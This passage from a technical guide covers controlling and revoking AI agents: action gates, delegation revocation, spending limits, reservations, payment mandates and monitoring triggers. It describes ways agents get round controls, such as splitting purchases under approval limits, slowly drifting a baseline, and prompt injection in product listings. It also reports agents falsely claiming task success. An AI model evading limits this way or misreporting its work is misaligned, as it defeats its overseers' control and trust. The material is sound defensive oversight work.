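These results hold only if every action passes through the gate. The connecting code takes about 22 lines of Python, but somebody has to find every tool that can change something, and a forgotten tool will bypass the gate. Khan's stronger version uses the operating system to block each tool's network connections to anything except the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error, which is much easier to notice than an unauthorised order. Shared files and other local routes need separate restrictions. If the gate is down, the connecting code has to block the action.

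Khan designed both the gate and its tests. His proofs cover a model of the gate's logic rather than the whole program. The idea is simple enough that an operator could add the same four checks to an existing gateway.

### Which sub-agents should lose their permission

Suppose the manager's purchasing agent and a maintenance agent, which reports to the head of facilities, both use a price-comparison agent. That agent delegates some searches to a catalogue reader. The manager wants to stop the purchasing agent from using price comparisons.

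In this case, the obvious method of revoking everything below the purchasing agent would also shut down the price-comparison agent and the catalogue reader for the head of facilities, who still needs them and is entitled to use them. The method assumes that delegations form a tree in which every agent has one parent.

VERA, the method for withdrawing a single delegation that Liu and colleagues propose, treats delegations as arrows in a network. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path of valid delegations connects it to somebody entitled to grant it. When the manager withdraws a delegation,

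agents that lose authority = agents reachable before − agents still reachable afterwards

In the example, both shared agents keep their authority because they remain reachable through the maintenance agent. They would lose it if the maintenance agent had never used them.

Liu and colleagues tested this on recorded LangGraph workflows. In all 320 withdrawals that left a shared agent with another valid delegation, VERA preserved the agent, whereas revoking the whole subtree removed it. They chose these cases because they contained the problem, so the perfect scores follow from the method's definition. Of the 47 workflow diagrams they also examined from published LangGraph applications, 31 had at least one part with several parents. The diagrams show the order of work rather than permissions, but they suggest that sharing is common.

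A revocation can also reach too few agents. If the catalogue reader belonged to another company, a search of the workshop's own records would not find it. In the tests, revocations limited to one organisation's records missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where an agent in another organisation should have lost its authority. A revocation can similarly miss an agent that is offline. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, point out that an agent may start up after a revocation and present a permission it stored earlier, so services need to check the permission's origin when the agent next acts.

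When several delegations end at once, the software has to remove all of them before working out which agents are still reachable through the remaining ones. If the workshop ends the price-comparison agent's delegations from both the purchasing agent and the maintenance agent, software that checks each withdrawal separately finds that the other delegation still supports the agent, so it revokes nothing. Checking withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of almost 40,000 random combinations.

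VERA assumes that one valid delegation is enough, so it doesn't suit an agent that needs two people's approval. It also doesn't deliver the revocation to anyone. If the operator suspects that an attacker controls the price-comparison agent, the operator should revoke the agent itself rather than preserve its other delegations. Preserving them suits ordinary changes, such as the end of a project, when revoking the agent would disrupt a colleague's work for no benefit.

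### Ending one person's authority over a shared worker

VERA keeps the price-comparison agent running, but that agent may still be working on jobs it started for the manager. Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for ending those jobs without ending the ones for the head of facilities.

Suppose the manager's permission is at version 4. The operator first records in a permanent ledger that version 4 has ended. Zhu and Wang call this the root cut, because the manager's permission is the root of everything delegated from it. From then on, nobody can issue or extend a permission based on version 4. But the cut doesn't stop a job that already has its permission, because the supplier's system hasn't yet changed its rules.

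The operator next identifies the jobs that depend on version 4. This requires each job to record which permission it used, even if others would have been sufficient. A job can switch to the head of facilities' permission only if the switch is explicit, passes a new permission check and doesn't make the job larger. Without this rule, the worker could keep the manager's jobs going just by relabelling them. A job that needed permission from both the manager and the head of facilities has to end.

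Every service that the jobs could affect then installs a fence, a rule that refuses any action under version 4. These fences take effect at different times. Suppose the operator revokes permission at 17:00:00 and the supplier's fence takes effect at 17:00:08. The supplier accepts an order at 17:00:05 and refuses another at 17:00:09. The first order stands, and the supplier issues a receipt for it so that the operator knows about it.

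Messages between services can still go unnoticed. The ordering system might report that it has nothing left to send, then send one last message. The supplier might report that it has received nothing just before that message arrives. Both reports were true when made, but an order is on its way. The procedure therefore gives each message a unique identifier and requires a record of whether a known job accepted it, a fence refused it or it expired. Comparing totals isn't enough, because one missing message and one duplicate would cancel out.

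The operator finally gets one of three results:

- **Stopped:** every fence is in place, and the records account for every job and message.
- **Not stopped:** the records show that something can still act, such as an open job or an undelivered message.
- **Unknown:** some evidence is missing or contradictory, for example because a service didn't reply.

A status of "unknown" never changes to "stopped" just because time has passed. A job scheduled for Monday would be inactive all weekend, so an hour without activity doesn't prove that a job has been stopped, though many operators would be tempted to treat it as success.

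Zhu and Wang tested the procedure in 17 cases, using a worker program that tried to complete an action after acknowledging a cancellation. The action went through in both cases where the operator only cancelled, and in the one case with a root cut but no fence. It failed in both cases with a cut and a fence, and in two more in which one program restarted or held outdated records. The action was already scheduled in each comparison, so the fence must have stopped it.

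The test used simulated actions on a local system, with no real services. It supports the logic of the procedure but does not show how many suppliers, schedulers or software vendors could take part. The procedure also depends on a complete list of services, because a service missing from the list could continue to accept orders even though the procedure reported "stopped". A company that controls most of its own systems could adopt the main parts now by adding a permission version to every job and a unique identifier to every message, and setting a minimum accepted version at every gateway.

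### Completed actions and opaque services

Neither Khan's gate nor Zhu and Wang's procedure can undo an action that a service has already completed. An operator may be able to compensate for it with a new action that reduces the harm, such as returning goods or refunding a payment. Zhu and Wang treat compensation as a separate task that needs its own permission. The purchasing agent can't return the gloves after losing its access, and the workshop wouldn't want a malfunctioning agent to try, so a person or another agent needs a returns credential that the emergency revocation doesn't affect.

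The operator should install the fences first and then use the supplier's receipts as a list of what to reverse. If the workshop returns 20 boxes of gloves while a retry is still waiting, the agent's software may order them again. If an order timed out, somebody should check whether it reached the supplier, since arranging a return for goods that never shipped would create another error.

Some services can't provide the evidence that either approach needs. Suppose the supplier offers no way to look up an order, block the agent or set an expiry date. Its system may have dropped the cancelled order or may be holding it until Monday, and the workshop couldn't tell which from its own records. Khan's gate could have stopped the agent from sending the order, but it can't control what the supplier does with an order after releasing it.

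On Friday evening the workshop's report should therefore read "stopped" for the stock database and "unknown" for the supplier. It should also name the person who will phone the supplier before the gloves ship on Saturday.

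## Setting spending and action limits with warnings that arrive in time

If a spending limit had blocked the order, the workshop wouldn't have to phone its supplier about it. But some so-called limits don't block anything, and others take effect only after the money is spent.

The workshop has an alert, which stops nothing, and a hard limit, which refuses an order in advance. Many providers offer something in between, a limit enforced after metering, which blocks new requests once recorded spending reaches the limit. By then the agent may have spent more than the record shows. OpenAI's "hard spend limit" is of this kind despite its name. OpenAI's *Spend limits* states that enforcement is not instantaneous and that recorded spending can slightly exceed the limit.

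### Working out when to warn

An operator can calculate an alert threshold instead of picking a round percentage. The metering delay runs from the moment the agent spends money until the spending appears in the figure that triggers the alert. The response time runs from the alert until the agent can spend no more, so it covers the decision and propagation delays in the exposure formula. Committed spending is money that will fall due whatever anyone does, such as the cost of a job that has already started, and that the spending rate doesn't include. Then

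latest safe threshold = limit − spending rate × (metering delay + response time) − committed spending

Suppose an agent has a $1,000 limit and spends $4 a minute. The meter runs 30 minutes late, somebody can stop the agent within 10 minutes of an alert, and $60 is committed:

$1,000 − $4 × (30 + 10) − $60 = $780

When the meter shows $780, the agent has spent $900, because the last half hour's $120 hasn't appeared yet. It spends another $40 while somebody responds, and the $60 of commitments brings the total to the $1,000 limit. An alert at the conventional 80%, or $800, would come $20 too late.

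With a metering delay of 8 hours, the formula gives an alert threshold of −$1,020. The agent would spend its whole $1,000 budget in 250 minutes, but its first charge would take 480 minutes to appear. By then it would have spent $1,920, so even an alert on the first cent would be too late, and only a hard limit protects the budget. For this agent, an alert could work only if the metering delay were 225 minutes or less.

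The threshold should be calculated from the fastest rate at which the agent could spend. If a fault could push this agent to $20 a minute, the threshold with the 30-minute meter falls to $140. Ordinary work would trigger that alert in every budget period, and people would soon ignore it. Capping the agent at $6 a minute raises the threshold to $700, which is much more useful.

Monthly budgets have a similar problem. An agent that normally spends $900 a month would trigger the $780 alert around the 26th of every month, even when nothing was wrong. A daily limit of $50 would reveal a fault sooner and cap the loss at $50 a day. But a daily limit that small has to be a hard limit, because an agent spending $4 a minute would reach it in 12.5 minutes, too soon for a meter that runs 30 minutes late to give any warning.

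The workshop's alert threshold is $1,500, which is $500 below its limit. Its budget service registers each order immediately, so there is no metering delay. If the manager responds within 10 minutes, the alert comes in time for an agent spending up to $50 a minute. If the manager is asleep for 8 hours, that rate drops to about $1 a minute.

### How late the providers' figures are

Many operators rely on their cloud provider's billing alerts. Amazon Web Services (AWS) updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours after the previous update, and may refresh the underlying billing data only once a day. It warns that customers may pass a threshold before it can notify them. Customers can also set actions to run at a threshold, such as applying a policy that stops an account from starting more servers, but these actions depend on the same delayed data.

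Azure's cost data can arrive even later. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial* on budgets, the data typically arrives within 8 to 24 hours, and Azure compares it with the budget every 24 hours. An alert could therefore come up to two days after the spending. Azure's budgets only send notifications, so resources keep running after spending passes the limit.

Google Cloud offers budgets that only send alerts and newer ones that cap spending. *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that the caps use estimated costs at list prices because actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear. When estimated spending exceeds the cap, Google pauses new use of the service, but it finishes requests already in progress and charges for any excess. Each cap covers one service in one project, and only four services are eligible, including the Gemini API, which gives software access to Google's AI models. Google's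 *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says that a separate Gemini cap has a delay of about 10 minutes.

OpenAI's alerts let traffic continue, while its hard spend limit makes requests fail. Readers may still find older advice that OpenAI has no hard limit. *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a thread on the company's forum, quotes earlier documentation in which a project's budget was only a soft threshold.

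Anthropic also rejects requests once a customer reaches a spending limit. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly caps of $500, $1,000 or $200,000 for its standard tiers, and customers can set lower limits for the whole organisation or for a workspace (a subdivision of the account). A limit on the default workspace may miss some usage, including sessions of Managed Agents, the company's hosted agent service. Operators using that service should set an organisation-wide limit, which covers those sessions.

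| Control | How late the figures are | What happens at the limit | Spending in that time at $4 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS budget | 12 to 24 hours at worst | Notification, or an action configured in advance | $2,880 to $5,760 |
| Azure budget | 8 to 48 hours | Notification | $1,920 to $11,520 |
| Google Cloud alert budget | Typically up to a day, sometimes longer | Notification | $5,760 in a day |
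| Gemini project cap | About 10 minutes | New requests fail | $40 |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | "Not instantaneous", no figure stated | New requests fail | Unknown |
| Anthropic spend limit | No figure stated | New requests fail | Unknown |

The first three can't protect a $1,000 budget from an agent that can spend $4 a minute. The Gemini cap can if the operator sets it at about $900, which leaves room for the delay and the $60 of commitments. Google advises setting caps slightly below the true limit.

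More up-to-date spending figures usually cost more to get. AWS has no built-in spending cap for individual users of Bedrock, its service for running AI models. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* describes two ways to build one. The first reads billing reports, runs about an hour late and costs roughly $3.50 a month. The second reads the log of each request, works in near real time and costs about $15.50 a month. At $4 a minute, an agent could spend $240 during an hour's delay, so the extra $12 seems well spent. *Cost management — Updating budgets more frequently* (2025), from the data company Snowflake, describes a similar option that lets customers refresh budgets hourly in return for higher computing costs. An operator whose agents already send their requests through a gateway can count them there and multiply by the price instead of waiting for the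 bill.

Most limits reset, so a limit that stops an agent doesn't revoke its permissions. Anthropic's monthly caps lift at midnight UTC on the first of the month, and Google's lift at the start of the next period. A runaway agent that nobody has fixed or revoked by then can start spending again. If an administrator lifts an enforced Google cap by hand to restore service, the cap won't trigger again that month unless somebody also raises the amount. Lifting the cap to keep a website running could therefore remove the agent's limit as well.

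### What runaway spending looks like

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 reports of AI agents overspending, taken from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days while the software repeatedly compacted its conversation history. The largest loss for a single user was about $2,150. A second person checked the classifications and mostly agreed with them, but the amounts come from the users' own reports. Khan searched for overspending, so the collection can't show how common it is.

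In the $235 case, spending was slow, averaging about $59 a day. An alert set at $50, using billing data a full day late, would have reached the user when spending was about $109. Stopping then would have prevented more than half the loss, but data that late is useless against the agent that spends $4 a minute.

A developer reported that Gemini charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes even after they had deleted every API key, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*. Either the service was still accepting a deleted key, or earlier requests were billed late. The time of each request would show which happened, so an operator should save the request log before concluding that a revocation failed.

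### Two workers and one balance

Even an up-to-date balance doesn't guarantee a hard limit. Suppose $100 remains and two workers each want to place an $80 order. If the second worker checks the balance before the first has recorded its order, both read $100 and both orders pass the check. The agent then spends $160, which is $60 over the limit. With ten workers, the excess would be $700.

Khan reproduced this fault with agents that shared a budget. They overspent in all 30 runs without a lock but never with one, because a lock makes each agent wait its turn to read and change the balance. He built the test to trigger the fault, so the result doesn't show how often it occurs in practice, but 11 of the entries in his wider catalogue involved costs multiplying as agents delegated work.

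Some commercial controls leave the same gap. Anthropic's gateway lets companies limit each developer's spending on Claude. It checks the developer's past spending before each request but adds the new cost only after the response. A developer with $1 left could therefore start 50 requests at once, each costing $2, and exceed the limit by $99. Anthropic describes the gateway's figures as estimates that serve as a circuit breaker, which seems fair.

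The gateway also fails open by default, allowing a request if it can't reach its spending database within two seconds. An operator can switch it to fail closed, which would be safer for an agent that can spend faster than people can respond.

### Reserving money before spending it

A reservation fixes the problem by making each worker claim its money before it acts:

1. The worker calculates the most its action could cost, including tax and delivery, and asks the budget service to reserve that amount.
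2. The service checks that the money is available and sets it aside in a single, indivisible operation, known as an atomic one. No other worker can read the balance halfway through.
3. The worker places the order and attaches the reservation's identifier.
4. The service records the true cost once the supplier confirms it.
5. It releases the rest of the reservation for other work.
6. If the worker disappears, its reservation expires after a set time, and the service finds out what happened to the order before releasing the money.

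For the two workers, with a $1,000 limit, the record would look like this:

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $900 | $0 | $100 |
| First worker reserves $80 | $900 | $80 | $20 |
| Second worker requests $80, and the service refuses | $900 | $80 | $20 |
| First worker's order turns out to cost $65 | $965 | $0 | $35 |
| Second worker reserves $30 for a smaller order, then crashes | $965 | $30 | $5 |

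The crash in the last row is the difficult case. If the worker never sent its order, the service should release the $30. If the order might have reached the supplier, releasing the money would let another worker spend it again. *Agent libOS* (2026), a proposed operating layer for agents, releases a reservation only if it can establish that the action never started. When the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it charges the full amount reserved. This may make part of the budget unavailable for a while, but it keeps spending within the limit.

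A worker that freezes for an hour could resume and send its order after its reservation has expired and the service has reassigned the money. Immediately before sending, the worker should therefore check that its reservation is still valid, and the gateway should refuse any order whose reservation has expired.

A lock inside one program can't protect a budget shared across several machines, so all the workers need to use one service or database that performs the second step as a single transaction. *Agent libOS* also allows a preliminary check that reserves nothing. It quickly rejects an order that obviously won't fit, but two workers can still both pass it at the same time, so it can't replace the reservation.

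The budget service can also help with revocation. If every costly action needs a reservation, the service can stop an agent's spending by refusing it new reservations. This works even if the supplier still accepts the agent's API key, provided the agent can't reach the supplier by another route. Anthropic's gateway supports a simple version of this for the people who use it. An administrator can set a person's cap to zero, which blocks their spending even after the cap would normally reset.

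### Costs nobody knows in advance

Reservations work best when the price is fixed. AI models are harder to budget for because providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. The length of the agent's question is roughly known in advance, but the length of the answer is not.

Khan's software reserves the most each call should cost, based on the length of the question and a maximum length for the answer. His default method reserved 6.2 times the true cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times. If $100 remains and calls that cost $1 each reserve $6, only 16 can run at once. A more exact method reserved about 1.0 to 1.1 times the true cost but added roughly one to two seconds to each call. The default suits a company with plenty of spare budget, but the more exact method is better when agents would otherwise wait for money that is reserved but won't be spent.

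Checking calls beforehand made a difference in Khan's tests. He gave an agent stuck in a retry loop a two-cent limit and ran it with five existing tools for controlling agents. All five exceeded the limit in all 30 runs, while his own software never did. Tools that only counted steps did worst, since a step can cost almost anything. In a related test with a limit of about half a cent, one of them exceeded it by 1,395%. Tools that tracked dollars allowed one call too many before blocking the next. That matters a great deal with a two-cent limit, but with a $1,000 limit one extra call is trivial unless many agents make theirs at once. A four-line counter that checked each call in advance also kept a single agent within its limit, so most operators can get the benefit without adopting Khan's software.

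Even a generous estimate can be too low. According to Khan, reasoning models can run up charges for hidden text that the maximum answer length doesn't limit. He recommends using the provider's reasoning controls as the main limit for these models. If a bill exceeds its reservation, the budget service should record the true cost, even if this makes the balance negative, then refuse new reservations until somebody corrects the estimate.

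A rented server is another open-ended cost, because it is billed by the hour until somebody turns it off. Google's spend caps don't pause these charges. The operator can instead reserve money for a fixed period, such as $24 for eight hours at $3 an hour. The server would shut down at the end of that period unless the agent obtained another reservation.

### Limits on emails, deletions and trades

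The same method works for actions that cost little but can do a lot of damage. An agent allowed 200 emails a day reserves one from its allowance before sending each email. The count should cover the people or records affected, since one email may go to 5,000 people and one database command may delete 10,000 records. If the agent can't tell how many records a command will delete, it can count them first and set a maximum in the command so that the database can't delete more.

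Trades need a little more care because an order can be only partly filled. Suppose a trading agent may hold at most $50,000 of one stock and orders $20,000 worth. The service reserves the full $20,000 of that limit. If the market fills $12,000 of the order and the agent cancels the rest, the service should release the other $8,000 only after the exchange confirms the cancellation, because the remainder could still be bought until then.

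A total doesn't control how fast an agent uses it. With a limit of 100 emails an hour that resets on the hour, the agent can send 100 at 9:59 and another 100 at 10:00. Anthropic limits requests to its models by a different method, called a token bucket, in which the tokens are simply units of allowance. The bucket refills continuously up to a maximum. If it holds 20 emails and gains two a minute, the most an agent can send in any period is

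20 + 2 × minutes

so it can send at most 140 in any hour, however it times them. If the agent normally sends one email a minute, the bucket would leave room for a short burst without allowing a flood.

Anthropic also limits how quickly usage can grow. In any minute, a customer can go only one step above its recent peak. An operator could apply the same rule to an agent's emails. The agent could then send more per minute over the course of an afternoon, but it couldn't jump from three a minute to 300.

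### Budgets shared among sub-agents

If an agent with $100 can give each of four sub-agents a $100 budget, the five agents can spend $500 in total. *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, prevents this by subtracting each sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. A parent with $100 that gives $25 to each of four sub-agents has nothing left. A parent whose budget for something is limited also can't give a sub-agent an unlimited budget for it.

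A simple error can defeat such a scheme. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent agent that handed over −$50 would have gained $50. It also ignored an exhausted dollar budget. The developers fixed both problems in the next version, but anyone building a budget service should test it with negative, zero and very large amounts.

Dividing a budget among sub-agents can stop one of them while money remains unspent. If four sub-agents get $25 each, and one needs $30 while the others use $5 each, the first runs out although the group has spent only $40. *Agent libOS* instead charges each action to the sub-agent and to every agent above it. Each of the four could then have a $40 limit, while the parent's $100 limit still caps the total. This uses the budget more fully, but the amount each sub-agent can spend depends on what the others have spent, and one that misbehaves can use up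 money the others need. Separate allowances seem better for sub-agents that handle untrusted material, such as web pages or incoming email.

An operator should also check what a "group limit" means in any product. In Anthropic's gateway, a group's limit applies to each member separately, so a limit of $100 a day for a group of 20 contractors allows $2,000 a day in total.

### Limits checked at the moment of payment

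Payment cards already work much like reservations. When a shop submits a payment, the card's issuer approves or declines it before the sale completes. Approval sets the money aside, and the final charge follows later. A company can give an agent its own card with a low limit, and the issuer will decline anything larger regardless of the AI model's output. Cancelling the card blocks new payments, but charges already approved can still go through. The final charge may also differ from the approved amount, as it often does at hotels, so even this limit needs a small margin.

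The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a Google design in which a user signs mandates for an agent's purchases, is meant to record what the user wanted, which a card limit doesn't do. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, renamed the mandates. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes how AP2 works when the user isn't present.

The user first signs "open" mandates that set conditions, which can include a budget and how often the agent may buy. These mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so a different agent can't use them. When the agent has chosen its goods, the merchant signs the finished basket, and the agent signs "closed" mandates for that basket and amount. The merchant checks the purchase mandate, and a credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, checks the payment mandate. If both match the user's conditions, the provider issues a payment credential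 for that basket, which the merchant's payment processor checks before taking the money.

| Arrangement | Limit | Who checks it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card issued for one agent | Amount for each payment or period | Card issuer | Cancelling the card |
| AP2 open mandate | The user's conditions, such as a total budget | Merchant and credential provider | Expiry, or the provider's refusal to issue credentials |
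| AP2 closed mandate | One amount for one basket | Merchant, credential provider and payment processor | Use or expiry |

A closed mandate should work only once. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) examines replay, in which somebody presents the same mandate again. Its signature and expiry time would still be valid, so the services also need to record which mandates they have already accepted. Otherwise, somebody could use a $50 approval four times and spend $200. Version 0.2 includes defences against this.

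Budgets that cover several purchases raise the two-worker problem again. Each merchant sees only its own sales, so it can't tell whether the user's total budget has run out. The credential provider can better keep the running total, and it should reserve each amount before issuing the credential. If the user signs mandates with two providers, somebody has to divide the budget between them.

To stop the agent before a mandate expires, the user should ask the credential provider to refuse the agent any new credentials, which it needs to pay. A credential already issued may still work, so the user should also ask when it expires. A short expiry time on the open mandate limits the damage if the provider responds slowly.

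Aviv and colleagues also show that a valid signature doesn't mean the user wanted the purchase. For example, an attacker can plant misleading text in a product listing, and the agent will sign a mandate for the wrong goods. The researchers catalogued 48 threats and rated eight of them high in at least one kind of deployment. They found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they demonstrated the attacks on a system they built. A manipulated agent still can't exceed a budget that the services enforce correctly, but it can waste all of it. Restricting the agent to a narrow list of merchants and products therefore adds protection beyond the budget.

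Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay give an agent a substitute for the user's card number. Before relying on either, an operator should find out whether the card issuer or the agent's software enforces the spending limit, and how long a cancelled credential keeps working.

Agents can also pay directly from a digital wallet. TechInformed's *AWS lets AI agents pay through Stripe and Coinbase* describes a preview service in which developers set a spending limit for each session before the agent starts, and AWS enforces it outside the agent. A wallet that holds only $50 and doesn't refill automatically adds a second limit that doesn't depend on AWS's software. AWS supports the x402 protocol, which lets a website request payment before providing a page or service. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) notes that existing security research concentrates on x402 and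 AP2, so operators considering newer protocols such as MPP or ACP will find less independent evidence about their security.

### Purchases split to stay under a limit

Suppose the workshop requires the manager's approval for any purchase over $500, and the agent buys an $1,800 drill press by ordering it as four parts at $450 each. Each order is under the limit, so the manager sees none of them. The agent could do this without intending to evade the rule, because trying a smaller order is an obvious way to finish the job after the gateway refuses one as too large.

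The workshop can fix this by applying the $500 threshold to the agent's total with each supplier over the past seven days. The first $450 part goes through. The second would bring the total to $900, so it waits for the manager. The service should include reserved orders in this total, or the agent could order all four parts at once before any of them counted.

The agent could still divide the purchase among several suppliers, so the workshop also needs its weekly limit of $2,000 across all of them. That limit should cover the manager's whole restocking job. If each new token, sub-agent or account starts with a fresh budget, the agent can get more money by creating another one. Similarly, a Google spend cap on one service in one project won't stop an agent from spending through another service or project it has permission to use, so the operator has to block the alternatives or count them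 against the same budget.

Running totals will delay some legitimate work. If the workshop normally spends $100 a day with the supplier, the agent will need approval by the sixth day even if every order is sensible. The manager could raise the weekly threshold to $900 and keep the $500 rule for single purchases. The agent would then need approval for the third drill-press part if it had bought nothing else that week, or for the first or second if it had made other purchases. If it spread the four parts over a month, the purchases would still go unnoticed unless the workshop also had alerts on suspicious behaviour or somebody recognised the parts on the invoices.

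## Deciding what triggers a revocation and who approves it

An alert on suspicious behaviour might catch the agent buying the drill press in parts, but the workshop would still have to decide whether an alert alone should stop the agent. That depends mostly on how often the alerts are wrong, which varies with what triggers them. The trigger can be a fixed rule, a statistical departure from the agent's past behaviour, or the judgement of another AI model.

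### Fixed rules

A fixed rule checks a call, or a fact about the agent, against a condition set in advance, such as a spending limit. The workshop might also revoke the purchasing agent's permission if the agent contacts a forbidden address, the manager who owns it leaves the company, or the restocking task passes its end date.

Software can check such conditions almost instantly. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) timed a rule-based monitor that looked for wrong answers in agents' records. The monitor took a median of 7 microseconds per record, while the agent's model took 3.6 seconds to do the work. A gateway can also refuse requests quickly. In a single lab run in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a login to a decoy server raised an alert, and a gateway refused a request from the same client within 303 milliseconds.

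A rule that acts quickly can still be inaccurate. For three of the models in the first of these studies, the monitor's warnings were no better than random ones, and one of its number patterns also matched list numbering and parts of dates. Precise rules do better. *Parallax* (2026) tested a security system on 50 ordinary development actions, and its fixed rules blocked none of them. The system's strictest setting, which also ran a classifier on every action, blocked 18. But 50 actions are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 6% for the fixed rules, which would be far too high for a company whose agents make a million calls a day.

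A rule that revokes an agent's access when its owner leaves depends on accurate, up-to-date personnel records. If a clerk records the departure a week late, the agent keeps its access for that week. Recording a transfer as a departure cuts off the agent's access needlessly.

Rules also miss harm that nobody anticipated or that isn't visible in the call. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. It deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another, because a file inside the project defines what "clean" means. They tested a rule checker, which refers doubtful cases to an AI model, on 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 69.6% of the tasks with the checker, compared with 71.6%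 when the agent ran unchecked.

### Departures from past behaviour

A statistical trigger compares the agent's behaviour with a profile of what is normal, so it needs no list of forbidden actions. *TraceAegis* (2025) builds its profile from each tool's input and output and the order of the calls, which a gateway can record without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. If the purchasing agent has always read the stock level before ordering, an order without that step would deviate from the profile.

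Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, built a monitor for agents that operate a desktop computer. It scores each step by how much it differs from the steps in successful tasks. Unusually long output raises the score, as does text in which the agent writes that its approach isn't working. The monitor then updates a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score − 0.5)

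One odd step raises the total only briefly, but several in a row push the total over the alarm threshold. The monitor caught 42.3% of failed tasks, a median of 31 steps before they ended, and raised false alarms on 6.6% of successful ones. Asking the agent whether it had succeeded would have been much less useful, since it claimed success in 64 of its 71 failures.

The method's statistical guarantee covers only false alarms, not how many failures the monitor will catch. Kumar and colleagues found it weak at detecting failures that happen quickly and without visible struggle. They studied failed tasks rather than attacks, and an attacker who has taken over an agent may show little sign of struggle.

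False alarms are a problem for other detectors too. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites one with a false-alarm rate of 66.7% on harmless data, and *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that catch most attacks but also flag 29.3% of harmless runs. A change in legitimate work, such as a yearly stocktake, can look as unusual as an attack. If the profile keeps updating, an attacker can change the agent's behaviour gradually until the harmful pattern counts as normal.

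Products that use this method can be slow. Microsoft's Entra builds a baseline for each agent and flags unfamiliar resources or a sudden rise in sign-ins. Microsoft classes all its risk detections for agents as "offline", which it says can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports. An agent making 30 calls a minute could make 86,400 in that time. The flag also doesn't affect access unless an administrator has set up a policy that blocks risky agents. Microsoft warns that without such a policy, a compromised agent can keep its access indefinitely. It advises running the policy in report-only mode first, which shows which agents it would have blocked.

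### Judgement by another model

A second AI model can consider what the user asked for, which a rule or a profile can't easily do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the coding agent's riskier actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. The classifier starts with a fast yes-or-no check and reasons at length only about flagged actions.

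On 10,000 real tool calls, the fast check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two checks together wrongly blocked 0.4%. Together, they missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond the agent's instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to.

An AI approver built by Wu and colleagues made this kind of judgement in a median of 3.2 seconds per command. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, shows the approver what changed, and then keeps or discards the result. On tasks with hidden harm, this reduced the harm rate to 7.8%, and the approver blocked only 1% of otherwise identical harmless tasks. When the same approver couldn't see a command's effects, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. An approver that can't tell what a command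 will do apparently must either miss harm or block most harmless tasks.

Under auto mode, harm occurred in 62.7% of the same tasks. But Wu and colleagues designed these tasks to defeat checks that read only text, and they ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so the figure isn't a fair measure of Anthropic's product. Caper can't take back an email or a payment, so its sealed copy has no network access, and it would need a simulated supplier to test the workshop's orders.

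A simple text classifier can sometimes catch an agent's failures better than an AI judge can. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared the two at detecting agents' false claims to have finished a task. For the same amount of human review, the classifiers found four to eight times as many false claims as the best AI judge, and ran 3,300 times faster. An operator should try a cheap classifier before paying for a model to read every call.

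### Ten harmful calls in a million

Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alerts when harm is rare. Suppose a company's agents make a million calls a day, ten of which are harmful. The detector catches 99% of harmful calls and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones:

true alerts = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of alerts that are true = 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

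If the company cut off an agent on every alert, it would be wrong about 99 times in 100. With 1,000 agents each making 1,000 calls a day, and false alarms falling at random, about 630 agents would lose access at least once on a given day. Having people check the alerts first, at five minutes each, would take 84 hours of work a day and require more than ten full-time staff.

Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more than raising the detection rate. Cutting false alarms from 0.1% to 0.01% removes 900 false alerts a day, while raising detection from 99% to 100% adds only one true alert every ten days. For half the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one harmless call in 100,000.

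The monitor that Kumar and colleagues built has a much higher false-alarm rate, but its alarms are more often right because about a fifth of the tasks failed. In 100 tasks with that failure rate, it would raise about eight true alarms and five false ones. If only one task in 1,000 failed, the same monitor would raise more than 150 false alarms for each true one. An operator comparing products should ask for the false-alarm rate and use it to estimate how many false alarms the company's own traffic would produce.

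A second check can clear most of the false alerts. Anthropic's slower check removed about 95% of the fast check's false alarms. If a second check did as well here and kept nine in ten true alerts, the company would have about 50 false alerts and nine true ones a day, which staff could review in five hours. The second check would also miss one more harmful call a day.

Waiting for several alerts about the same agent also reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if the false alarms were independent. Three independent false alarms in a row would happen about once in a billion tries. In practice, an agent with a legitimate but unusual job may trigger the same false alarm on every call.

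### What people notice

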